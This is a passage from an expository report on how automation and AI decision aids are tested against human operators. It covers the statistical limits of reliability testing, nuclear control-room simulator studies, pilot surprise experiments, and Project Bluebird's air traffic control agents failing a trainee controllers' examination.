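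A bound of 1 per cent is weak for most safety work. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios takes 30,000 runs without a failure, and measuring controllers to the same standard in half-hour exercises would take 15,000 hours of simulator time. Comparisons of rare failures therefore have to take the human failure rate from field data.

The most critical systems would need impractically long testing. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is that a critical system should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the probability of it running another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free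 hours would first require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, they expected ten copies tested in parallel to run for 114,155 years before the first failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system makes few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day would need 1.3 years. Many decision aids fall between these extremes, but Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check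 whether each answer was right.

These limits apply to extreme requirements, which a decision aid may not have to meet. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where people are known to fail often, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object that some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, when what a test can show depends on the system and the money available. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore likewise argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all cases.

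Computers have also become much faster. Pepper and colleagues' twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed. A thousand copies could run 30 million hours of traffic in 25 days, enough to bound the failure rate at one in ten million hours if no failures occurred. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the old limit, but pointed out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the check that decides whether each answer was correct. A computer can easily detect that two aircraft came too close, but a legal yet foolish instruction is harder to detect.

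Running more scenarios does not correct a biased simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into the simulator's bias and the chance variation in each sample, and only the chance variation shrinks as data accumulate. In their invented example, 17 of 500 scenarios on the road produce a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 in the simulator. These rates, 3.4 and 2.25 per cent, are too far apart to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rates agree within two percentage points, as the check requires. The check works for near misses, but when failures are very rare the real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none will pass.

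### Importance sampling and prior evidence

Importance sampling finds rare failures with fewer runs. The tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in service, then weights each result by the situation's frequency in service divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose storms make up one in 1,000 situations in service but half of the runs in a 1,000-run test. Each storm run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the program fails in 50 of the 500 storms and in none of the 500 calm runs, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 runs to produce one failure.

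The calm runs are the weak point, because by the rule of three, the failure rate in calm weather could still be as high as 0.6 per cent after 500 runs without a failure. That is 60 times the estimate for the whole of service. Importance sampling makes a test efficient for dangers the tester already knows about, and it depends on a trustworthy model of how often each situation occurs.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count evidence from before the test, such as a careful design process or a simple backup system. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two statements they can justify, and the method calculates the least favourable result across every set of beliefs consistent with them.

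Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a conservative Bayesian method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under classical statistics, claiming with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. The method assigns the remaining 10 per cent of belief to a failure rate barely worse than the human one, because an unsafe car with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. If the assessor's initial confidence is 10 per cent, the car needs 476 million miles without a fatality.

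Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the total by a factor of four, but the total remains large. The method can also mislead if used carelessly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

Doubts about whether test results are independent further limit the confidence that testing can give. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor assign some probability to successive results being linked. Failure-free runs then raise confidence at first but can eventually lower it, because a very long record without failures becomes evidence that the test cases are too easy or that the checking misses failures. This fall does not occur for software simple enough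 to be free of faults, such as some nuclear protection systems. If the assessor gives a 70 per cent probability to perfection and 10 per cent to linked results, confidence under their formula levels off at about 88 per cent, however long the test continues.

The 2020 study also considered a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. With 99 per cent certainty it needs another 19 million clean miles there, and with 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The same calculation would apply if the first city were a simulator and the second were real operation, so a small doubt about the simulator can add more miles of real driving than were driven in the simulator. Running the simulator for longer would not remove the doubt. Beyond a certain point,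 more clean miles in the first city increase the number required in the second, because a flawless record makes it more likely that the first city was safer.

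## How operators in simulators differ from operators at work

Researchers who compare people with automation usually measure both in a simulator, so the human baseline depends on how operators behave there. At work, most shifts pass without an emergency, nobody announces one in advance, and a wrong decision can injure people. If operators act faster in a simulator than they would at work, the comparison favours them over the automation, and designers may leave them a task they cannot do in time there.

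In the early 1980s a US nuclear research programme tried to measure this difference directly. It timed control room crews in training simulators and compared their times with records of similar events in real plants. The work mattered for automation because, under a draft industry standard, N660, operators' response times determined which safety actions designers could leave to people.

### The N660 time test

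Designers had often followed a "ten-minute rule" that no safety system could depend on an operator in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written basis for the rule, and designers frequently used other times. A committee of the American Nuclear Society began work on a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, wanted more automation, so it voted against the first draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. The drafters recognised that they had no data to justify any particular figure.

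The draft standard worked by subtraction:

time left to start acting = time until the plant reaches a design limit − time until the first alarm − time the equipment needs to take effect − time the operator needs to carry out the action

The last term allowed at least 45 seconds for each switch or control. The time left then had to exceed a minimum. In the 1981 draft, this was 5 minutes for fairly frequent faults (Condition II), 10 minutes for infrequent ones (Condition III) and 20 minutes for the rarest and most severe accidents (Condition IV). Otherwise, the designers had to automate the action or change the plant to allow more time.

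Suppose a fault would take a plant past a design limit in 15 minutes. The first alarm sounds after one minute, a backup pump needs three minutes to take effect, and the operator has to use two switches. That leaves the operator 9.5 minutes to begin acting. The designers could rely on an operator for a Condition II fault, but would have to automate the action for a Condition III fault.

The minimum rose with severity because the drafters expected operators to need longer to recover from the shock of a serious accident and to recognise an unfamiliar one. The test involved no automation. It assumed that an automatic system would act in time and checked only whether people would. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) mentioned the alternative of comparing estimates of how reliably operators and automation would perform the action,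 but considered the models and data of the time too poor for it.

### What the crews did in the simulator

Serious accidents were too rare to supply the response times, so Bott and Haas proposed collecting most of the data in training simulators and using the few available plant records to calibrate the results. If crews were consistently twice as slow in real plants, for example, engineers could double the simulator times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran the programme for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then replaced the Atomic Energy Commission.

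*Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) summarises the results from 34 crews who worked through a total of 21 accident sequences in simulators of pressurised water reactors, which make steam in a separate circuit from the water that cools the core. It also covers another 24 crews who faced 10 events in a simulator of a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself.

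Beare and colleagues ran the boiling water reactor exercises during the operators' refresher training. The crews came from three electricity companies, and the full-scope simulator copied the control room of one of them. Operators did not know which fault was coming and were to respond as they would in a plant. A computer checked the position of every switch four times a second. The response time ran from the first sign of the fault, usually an alarm, to the first correct action by anyone in the crew.

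The table gives the results for six of the ten events. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 per cent of crews would be expected to respond. Designers were meant to use this figure under N660 so that the standard would cover slow crews as well as typical ones.

| Event | Condition | Median | 95th percentile | N660 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump stops | II | 10 s | 55 s | 300 s |
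| Condenser tube leaks | II | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Condenser loses vacuum | II | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |
| Plant loses outside power | III | 12 s | 55 s | 600 s |
| Relief valve sticks open | III | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Fuel element is damaged | IV | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |

Five of the seven Condition II events met the five-minute minimum, one of them by three seconds. The loss of vacuum missed it by the most, but its times were measured from the start of the fault because nearly every crew acted before the alarm.

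The severity of an event had no visible effect on how fast crews responded. They responded fastest to the damaged fuel element, the only Condition IV event, because its alarms were unmistakable and the first response was simple. The stuck relief valve took much longer, partly because an operator had to walk to a panel at the back to identify the valve. Beare and colleagues doubted that their crews felt any special stress in a simulated accident, so the exercises could not test the drafters' main reason for allowing more time.

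The response times were roughly lognormal (their logarithms followed a bell curve). Most crews responded fairly quickly, and a few took several times as long. The percentiles that Beare and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, a measure of this spread, ranged from about 0.45 for the loss of vacuum to about 1.3 for a loss of cooling during shutdown.

Crews also left out about 5 per cent of the actions their procedures required. In the boiling water exercises they missed 33 of 614, or 5.4 per cent. The standard handbook of the time gave a rate of 0.3 per cent. Many of the missed actions were minor housekeeping, and forgetting one step that involved four switches counted as four errors. Unfamiliar equipment may also have contributed. Crews from the company whose control room the simulator copied missed 3.1 per cent, while those from the second company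 missed 10.4 per cent. The third company's crews missed none, but there were only three such crews.

Other features of the exercises made crews look faster than they would be in a plant. When the controller for the reactor's water supply failed, the alarm sounded after only about eight seconds, but eight of the crews had already acted. Beare and colleagues attribute this to alertness, since the crews expected something to happen at any minute. The crews also had four or five members, whereas two or three people would normally run a reactor in a plant. Response time was measured to the first correct action by anyone, so each extra person gave the crew another chance of a quick response. If people respond independently, the chance that at least one member is faster than average is 75 per cent in a crew of two and 94 per cent in a crew of four.

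### The calibration against plant records

Researchers at Memphis State University collected the field data. They searched plants' incident reports to the regulator for events like those in the simulator, then visited those plants and used the logs to reconstruct when the operators had first acted. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* (1983), a later volume in the same series as Beare and colleagues' report, compares the field and simulator data using the same measure for both, the time to the first correct manual action.

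Experienced operators of boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field, according to Krois and Haas, and their times varied less. Relatively inexperienced operators of pressurised water reactors took at least as long in the simulator as operators typically took in the field. Simulator and field times for this second group became more comparable when a later analysis used field data from the plant that the simulator copied. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but certainly not conclusive.

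A factor of six would be more than enough to reverse a decision about automation. Consider an invented safety action that someone must begin within 180 seconds. In the simulator the median crew starts after 40 seconds, and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.6. For lognormal times,

share of crews in time = Φ(ln(time available / median) / spread)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. In the simulator this is Φ(ln(180/40)/0.6), or Φ(2.51), which is 99.4 per cent. The next column multiplies the median by 6.5 and leaves the spread unchanged.

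| | Simulator | Field, if 6.5 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Median response | 40 s | 260 s |
| Crews acting within 180 s | 99.4% | 27% |
| Time within which 95% of crews act | 107 s | 698 s |

An automatic system that acted in time in 97 per cent of cases would look slightly worse than crews in the simulator but would be far better than crews in the plant. If the rule were that 95 per cent of crews must act in time, designers could leave the action to operators based on the simulator results, but would have to automate it based on the field results. Even if crews were only 1.7 times slower in the plant than in the simulator, rather than 6.5 times, fewer than 95 per cent would act in time.

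The real exercises were sensitive in the same way. Multiplying the 95th percentile times by six, the lower end of the range, would put all seven Condition II events over the five-minute minimum, including the four that had met it easily. The damaged fuel element event would still be well within its 20 minutes. This calculation is rough because it applies one average factor to events whose factors may differ.

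The field data had serious weaknesses. Krois and Haas report that usable records were scarce, that the titles of incident reports could be misleading, and that plants differed in what they recorded and how precisely. Operators who kept logs by hand usually rounded times to the nearest minute, and often wrote them down later from memory. A ten-second response would be logged as taking either zero minutes or one. Rounding alone should not make responses look longer on average, because the errors go in both directions, but it makes the records almost useless for studying quick responses.

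The difference may be exaggerated because the researchers found events through incident reports. Plants write these when something has gone wrong, so a fault that an operator corrected within seconds might not have been reported. The revised result for pressurised water reactors also shows how much the choice of plants could affect the findings. Operators of boiling water reactors may therefore have been less than six times faster in the simulator, but a designer could safely ignore the measured gap only if these weaknesses accounted for most of it.

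A single conversion factor would not have been enough even with better records. In *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982) separated sudden faults from those that develop gradually. In the field, operators took much longer to respond to gradual faults, and their times varied much more. The simulator data did not show this pattern, although crews took longer over some gradual faults, such as the loss of condenser vacuum, than over a sudden pump failure. A factor calculated from sudden faults would therefore underestimate how long operators take to respond to gradual ones. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky attribute the extreme variation in the field to the wide variety of circumstances in which real faults occur, which the simulator exercises had not reproduced.

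Calibration also works best for frequent events, which matter least. Beare and colleagues chose their ten events partly because they happened often enough in plants to leave records, and seven of the ten were of the most frequent kind. Operators repeatedly practise for a major loss of cooling water, but none had ever faced a real one of the size that plants are designed to survive. Any correction for the most severe accidents therefore has to be based on milder ones, and nobody can check whether it still applies.

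The programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, concluded from the comparison that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for assigning tasks to operators. Operators need enough time to succeed, but they can still fail when they have it. The report proposed a computer model to predict how long a crew would take to complete an action correctly, allowing for errors and recovery from them. The model's predictions for a failed relief valve broadly agreed with the field data. This is modest evidence that simulator data can contribute to good predictions when analysts combine them with a study of the task, but it rests on one kind of event.

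### Expectation, startle and surprise

Krois and Haas thought it reasonable that operators in training would expect emergencies and so notice symptoms sooner. Beare and colleagues add that in ambiguous or slowly developing situations, operators at work are reluctant to act until they clearly have to. A slight fall in a plant's output might come from a faulty meter or a change in the weather, and an operator who reduces power for no reason costs the company money. In a simulator, the same fall is almost certainly the start of the exercise. This would explain why gradual faults slowed operators so much more in the field.

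The plant records cannot be used to separate the effect of expectation from the effects of other differences between a simulator and a plant, such as stress, crew size and equipment. Investigators can isolate it in experiments with pilots by presenting the same emergency in the same simulator with and without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams did this in a 2013 study of how well airline training prepares pilots for abnormal events. They found that pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned.

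Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that the earlier study did not report whether the pilots had been surprised. Their own experiment checked this and distinguished surprise from startle. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang, and it brings a burst of stress. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and it forces them to work out what is happening before they can choose the right procedure. A slow, silent change can surprise pilots without startling them, and they can be startled by a bang they knew was coming.

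Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, flew a moving simulator at the Dutch institute TNO. The emergency was a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots first reviewed the standard recovery procedure and practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice. In one run, the experimenters said that the stall would come when the aircraft reached a landmark. In the other, they let the pilot believe that a different experiment, on illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the stall, they asked the pilot to rate any feelings of sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles, away from the flight instruments. This run combined the false belief with the distraction, so the results can't separate their effects.

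Landman and colleagues scored four parts of the recovery: disconnecting the automatic throttle early, pushing the nose down first, not pulling up again too hard, and using the trim control. Fourteen of the twenty pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised. Six of them met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer. The other six pilots met the same number, so the average drop across all twenty was 1.35 criteria. The pilots confirmed in their ratings that they had been more surprised, and they also reported being more startled but not significantly more anxious.

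The distraction makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to surprise, since a pilot looking away from the instruments will do worse even if they half expect a stall. However, the pilots said the distraction resembled those in real flying. The experiment was easier than airline flying in one respect, because the pilots had practised the recovery shortly beforehand, whereas an airline pilot may not have practised it for months. All of them recovered without a large loss of height, so recording only whether the aircraft survived would have shown no difference between the two runs.

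Expecting an event changes a person's score much more readily than a program's. A program that detects stalls from airspeed and the angle of the wing will respond the same way whether or not anyone has announced one. Pilots who know that a stall is coming have an advantage in the comparison that they will not have in service. Designers can also overlook the effect of expectation, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds to a fault in MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system.

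### The Flight 1549 simulations

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board used a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

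In its 2010 report, the Board counted fifteen usable attempts in which pilots turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust. They landed successfully in seven of thirteen attempts at LaGuardia and one of two at Teterboro, in New Jersey. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia and did not reach the runway. The Board considered the immediate turns unrealistic because a real crew needs time to recognise what has happened and decide what to do.

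A single failed run is weak statistical evidence. Even if the delay had made no difference, the pilot would still have had about a 47 per cent chance of failing. The physics is more convincing, because an aircraft without thrust loses height every second, and this one was also flying away from the runway. Delay therefore certainly reduces the chance of success, but one run cannot show by how much per second.

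Unlike the real crew, the simulator pilots also knew before the run began that both engines would fail and would not restart, and which runway they would try to reach. Using their eight successes in fifteen as the human baseline for an automatic landing system would therefore measure how well pilots can fly a glide that somebody else has chosen. Measuring the whole decision would require pilots who did not know that the engines were about to fail, and each pilot could take part only once before learning what to expect.

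### Larger databases from the same simulators

Later nuclear research has collected far more simulator data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's SACADA system records how licensed crews perform during their regular simulator training. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database* (Azarm, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses 25,784 crew performances covering 2,014 actions. Each record describes the circumstances and rates the result on a scale from excellent to unsatisfactory.

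Azarm and colleagues use these records to estimate how often crews would fail at a particular action. They describe the action by 31 factors and search for records with similar descriptions. The factors with the largest effects must match, but a few of the others may differ. In one example, records that matched on 28 factors contained one failure in 103 performances, and those that matched on 27 contained none in 141. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the analysts could pool them. Pooling them lowered the estimated failure rate from 0.44 to 0.34 per cent.

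The 614 required actions in the 1982 boiling water exercises were too few to estimate rates this small for a specific kind of action. The statistical test, however, compares one group of training records with another. If crews are more alert in every training session than at work, all the records share the same error, and pooling more of them does not remove it. An automatic system that failed 0.5 per cent of the time would look worse than crews who fail 0.34 per cent of the time in training, but it would be better if those crews failed twice as often in the plant.

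Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear accident use several methods of human reliability analysis to predict how likely operators are to fail, and the methods can disagree. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of these methods at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, whose research simulator has also been used for experiments on automation. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews would perform in set scenarios. Real crews then worked through the scenarios in the simulator, and independent experts compared the predictions with what the crews had done. The first phase used a simple and a complex version of a steam generator tube rupture, and the plan for later phases included accidents in which the plant loses its feedwater.

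This design can show when a method predicts the wrong failures or the wrong reasons for them. But the benchmark was the behaviour of crews in a simulator, not the record of real accidents. A method's predictions could match the Halden crews closely and still be too optimistic for crews who have no reason to expect an accident that day. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the Oak Ridge programme's attempted comparison with plant records. Automatic plant logs that recorded the time of every switch operation, as the computer did in the 1982 simulator, would remove the errors of rounding and memory, but researchers would still have very few severe accidents to study.

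## Grading the decisions: AI agents in the air traffic controllers' examination

When an operator and a program handle the same scenario, their response times are easy to measure, but the quality of their decisions is harder. Investigators can score a decision by what happened next in the simulation, by what experts think of it, or by how closely it matches what people did in the same situation.

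The methods can give different results for the same decision. Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A controller clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, waits until they have passed, then clears it to climb the rest of the way. A program clears it to climb all the way at once, because it predicts the aircraft will be well above the other before their paths cross. The aircraft climbs as predicted and the two never come close.

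The program did slightly better on outcome, since the aircraft kept the required separation and the climb was more efficient. An expert would mark the program down, because a slow climb or a missed radio call could have put both aircraft at the same height. Grading by agreement with the controller would also lower the program's score, but it would equally penalize turning one aircraft behind the other, which the expert might accept.

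Outcome scores are objective and easy to collect. Pepper and colleagues' digital twin automatically counts losses of separation (when two aircraft come closer than the minimum) and instructions issued, measures fuel use, and checks whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed. But each run shows only one way events could have gone. Experts can consider the others, though they are slow, disagree with one another, and may dislike a sound decision only because no controller would have made it.

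Agreement with controllers is easy to score when there is an archive of past decisions, but the human decision counts as correct even when it was poor, and a program gets no credit for finding a better one. Agreement also has no natural pass mark. A program that matches a controller's solution in 60 per cent of conflicts is as typical as a colleague if two controllers also agree 60 per cent of the time, but it is an outlier if they agree 95 per cent of the time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) leaves the extent of agreement among controllers as a question for research. Controllers have also rejected their own earlier solutions when experimenters presented them as a program's.

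### The examination

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, relies mainly on expert judgement to grade its AI agents' decisions. The project tested the agents on a version of the simulator examination for trainee controllers.

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course. Besides classroom work, they practise on about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. They watch a radar display, keep notes on paper strips and speak to a person who plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on six competencies.

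Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course a program should have to master. They kept four competencies:

- Safety: keeping aircraft separated, by methods that would keep them apart even if the controller issued no further instructions.
- Controlling: giving timely and accurate instructions that suit each aircraft's performance.
- Planning: anticipating how the traffic will develop and preparing for it.
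- Coordination: handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level.

They left out communication, which includes using correct radio phrases and checking that pilots repeat instructions accurately. They also left out human factors, such as a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after a mistake. Written and oral examinations on subjects such as aviation law were also outside the scope.

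These omissions made the remaining competencies easier for the agents. A controller can speak to only one pilot at a time and has to decide who comes first, but the twin accepts several instructions at once. It also updates the flight strips automatically, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance. An agent therefore has more time to plan than a trainee with the same traffic.

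The agents could use the practice exercises before they took the three hidden tests. There was no fixed pass mark, but a candidate had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The assessor who read the instructors' reports could overlook small, isolated errors but would look for repeated ones.

### Checks on the test itself

The examination exercises are hand-made, so a small change in how fast an aircraft climbs could remove an intended conflict or create a new one. Carvell and colleagues checked for this by replaying in the twin the instructions that trainees had given in the college simulator, at the same moments, and measuring how far each aircraft strayed from its original path. Instructors suggested limits of 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, half the separation minimums.

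| Examination exercise | Trainee runs replayed | Aircraft within both limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The limits allow larger errors than they appear to, because a conflict involves two aircraft. If both were 2.5 miles out in opposite directions, the gap between them would change by five miles, the whole horizontal minimum. The average errors are more reassuring, since two aircraft each 0.26 miles out could change the gap by only about half a mile. The team also checked by hand every aircraft that exceeded a limit, to confirm that it had neither caused nor removed a conflict. The replays excluded aircraft that had received kinds of instruction the agents do not use.

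Pepper and colleagues did a similar check on 31 practice exercises, using 32 trainee runs of each. The average error for every exercise was well inside the limits, but an average over all the aircraft in an exercise can hide a large error for one of them.

Both checks compare one simulator with another, so they show that the agents faced nearly the same exercises as the trainees, but not that those exercises resemble real traffic. Pepper and colleagues tested the twin's predictions against real traffic, using a week of flights from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in the London airspace, the average error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent. The standard European performance model had errors of 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute.

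This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. The twin can represent this uncertainty by generating varied descents. Pepper and colleagues found that the distributions of descent times for generated and real 737-800s differed by an average of 32 seconds. But the examination used a separate model tuned to copy the college simulator. Carvell and colleagues leave exercises with realistic random variation to future work.

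For the other check, Carvell and colleagues measured how closely the graders agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Spearman's rho, which compares two instructors' rankings of the runs and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

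The two figures are almost the same evidence expressed in two ways. If there are m graders and no tied ranks,

mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven graders, a Kendall's W of 0.64 is equivalent to a mean Spearman correlation of 0.58 between pairs of graders. Carvell and colleagues shuffled the grades at random many times, and no shuffle produced agreement close to what they had measured. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

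Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. It is far better than chance, but with a rho of 0.59, two instructors could still rank the same runs quite differently. Only one instructor observed each examination run, so an individual grade is less dependable than the average of seven would be. The assessor's review of all three reports reduces this problem but does not remove it. Agreement between instructors also can't reveal a bias they all share, for example against manoeuvres that the college does not teach.

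Carvell and colleagues used the 19 runs to compare the graders and did not report whether trainees or agents scored higher. A matched-scenario comparison would require trainees to sit the examination in the digital twin under the agents' rules, and none did. Such a comparison now looks feasible, since NATS (2026) used the same technology to assess prospective trainees in autumn 2025.

### No loss of separation and a failing grade

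Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on the practice exercises. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising level sooner. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and levels. It repeatedly varies these plans and keeps the better ones, to find a set that is safe and efficient and delivers every aircraft to its agreed exit.

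Both agents failed. The developers revised Hawk, which took the examination again in August. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of every plan. Its instructions were less like those the college teaches, since it looked for highly efficient paths, whereas a controller would prefer orderly, repeatable ones.

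Computing speed accounts for part of the January result. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to restrict how far ahead one agent planned so that it could run in real time with the instructor. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed, which Cannon attributes to processing power rather than the agent's design. The failure still counts against that version, which would also have to keep up with real traffic, but it is weak evidence against the underlying method.

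In August, Hawk delivered every aircraft at its agreed level, after missing three in January. It also positioned aircraft earlier to make room for climbs and descents. Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk's developers had probably read the examiners' comments on the same exercises before the retest.

The Safety grades show most clearly what an outcome score can miss. Neither Falcon nor Hawk had a loss of separation in any exercise, but the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart. Hawk had six such failures and one unsafe clearance, for which it gave the necessary headings only afterwards. That is seven faults in three half-hour exercises, or about one every 13 minutes.

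A count of losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score, but 90 minutes is too short for that score to be strong evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with as many as two losses an hour.

An agent can have a clean record and still use a dangerous method. Suppose each of Hawk's seven faults would lead to a loss of separation once in 1,000 times, because a pilot misheard an instruction or climbed unusually slowly. Hawk would then complete the examination without a loss 99.3 per cent of the time. If it made faults at the same rate in a sector that was open all day, it would cause a loss about every nine days.

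Human controllers learn to give instructions that stay safe without a follow-up, and the examiners held the AI agents to the same rule. The rule exists partly because people get distracted and forget, so a program that rechecks every aircraft every few seconds could perhaps wait longer before acting. But the rule also protects against a failed radio, a slow pilot or a change in the wind, which closer attention can't prevent. Some of the safety margin may be unnecessary for a program, but nobody has measured how much, so the examiners had good reason to insist on all of it.

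A better outcome score could detect some of these faults by simulating each decision under many possible conditions. Kent and colleagues use this approach in another Bluebird agent, Mallard, designed for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Before Mallard issues an instruction, it simulates the next hour with different winds and slow pilot responses, and checks that aircraft would stay apart for 15 minutes if radio contact failed. It rejects any plan that leads to a loss of separation.

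The same calculation could grade other agents, though only against the disturbances its programmers included. It would be a poor check on Mallard, because Mallard tests its plans in the Bluebird twin. If the twin made descents too regular, both Mallard and a test run in the twin would fail to detect the same danger.

### The case for using examiners

Carvell and colleagues argue that academic researchers have simplified air traffic control to suit their algorithms, so that good results in their simulations are weak evidence of how well the algorithms would do the real job. The basic course is also simpler than the job, but its content comes from the regulator's requirements and covers the core of the work. Different kinds of agent can take the same test. Developers can also learn from the examiners' written reports what to fix, which they could not learn from a single score, and Hawk's progress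 between January and August supports this. The team hopes eventually to turn the examiners' comments into numerical measures that computers can apply.

This is a strong case for using the examination as a development tool, and Cannon says that passing or failing "wasn't the aim". Pepper and colleagues go further, describing Hawk as close to a passing grade. The results do not support their claim that current agents are nearing the proficiency of human controllers in routine situations, because the standard was that of a trainee after five months and Hawk was still failing the most important competency.

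Outsiders cannot repeat the examination, because NATS owns the exercises and keeps them private. The partners have since released a public version of the twin, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, and announced a competition for agents that run in it. This should let other researchers test the approach, though on different exercises.

The project does not appear to have published another examination result since August 2025. Mallard had tried only a few of the practice scenarios when Kent and colleagues described it. They planned a full examination and a comparison with controllers on matched scenarios. The partners also planned a shadow trial for 2026.

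The latest evidence on Hawk and Falcon comes from a less formal study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which controllers watched both agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, also showed the planned routes. The controllers frequently judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, though these findings are preliminary and the controllers gave no grades.

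Some of their criticisms of Hawk were nearly the opposite of the examiners'. In one case Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, although it was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. In another, Hawk kept an aircraft on a heading long after a controller would have let it resume its own route. Hawk may therefore be too cautious when there is little danger and not cautious enough when there is more, and counting losses of separation would not reveal either fault.

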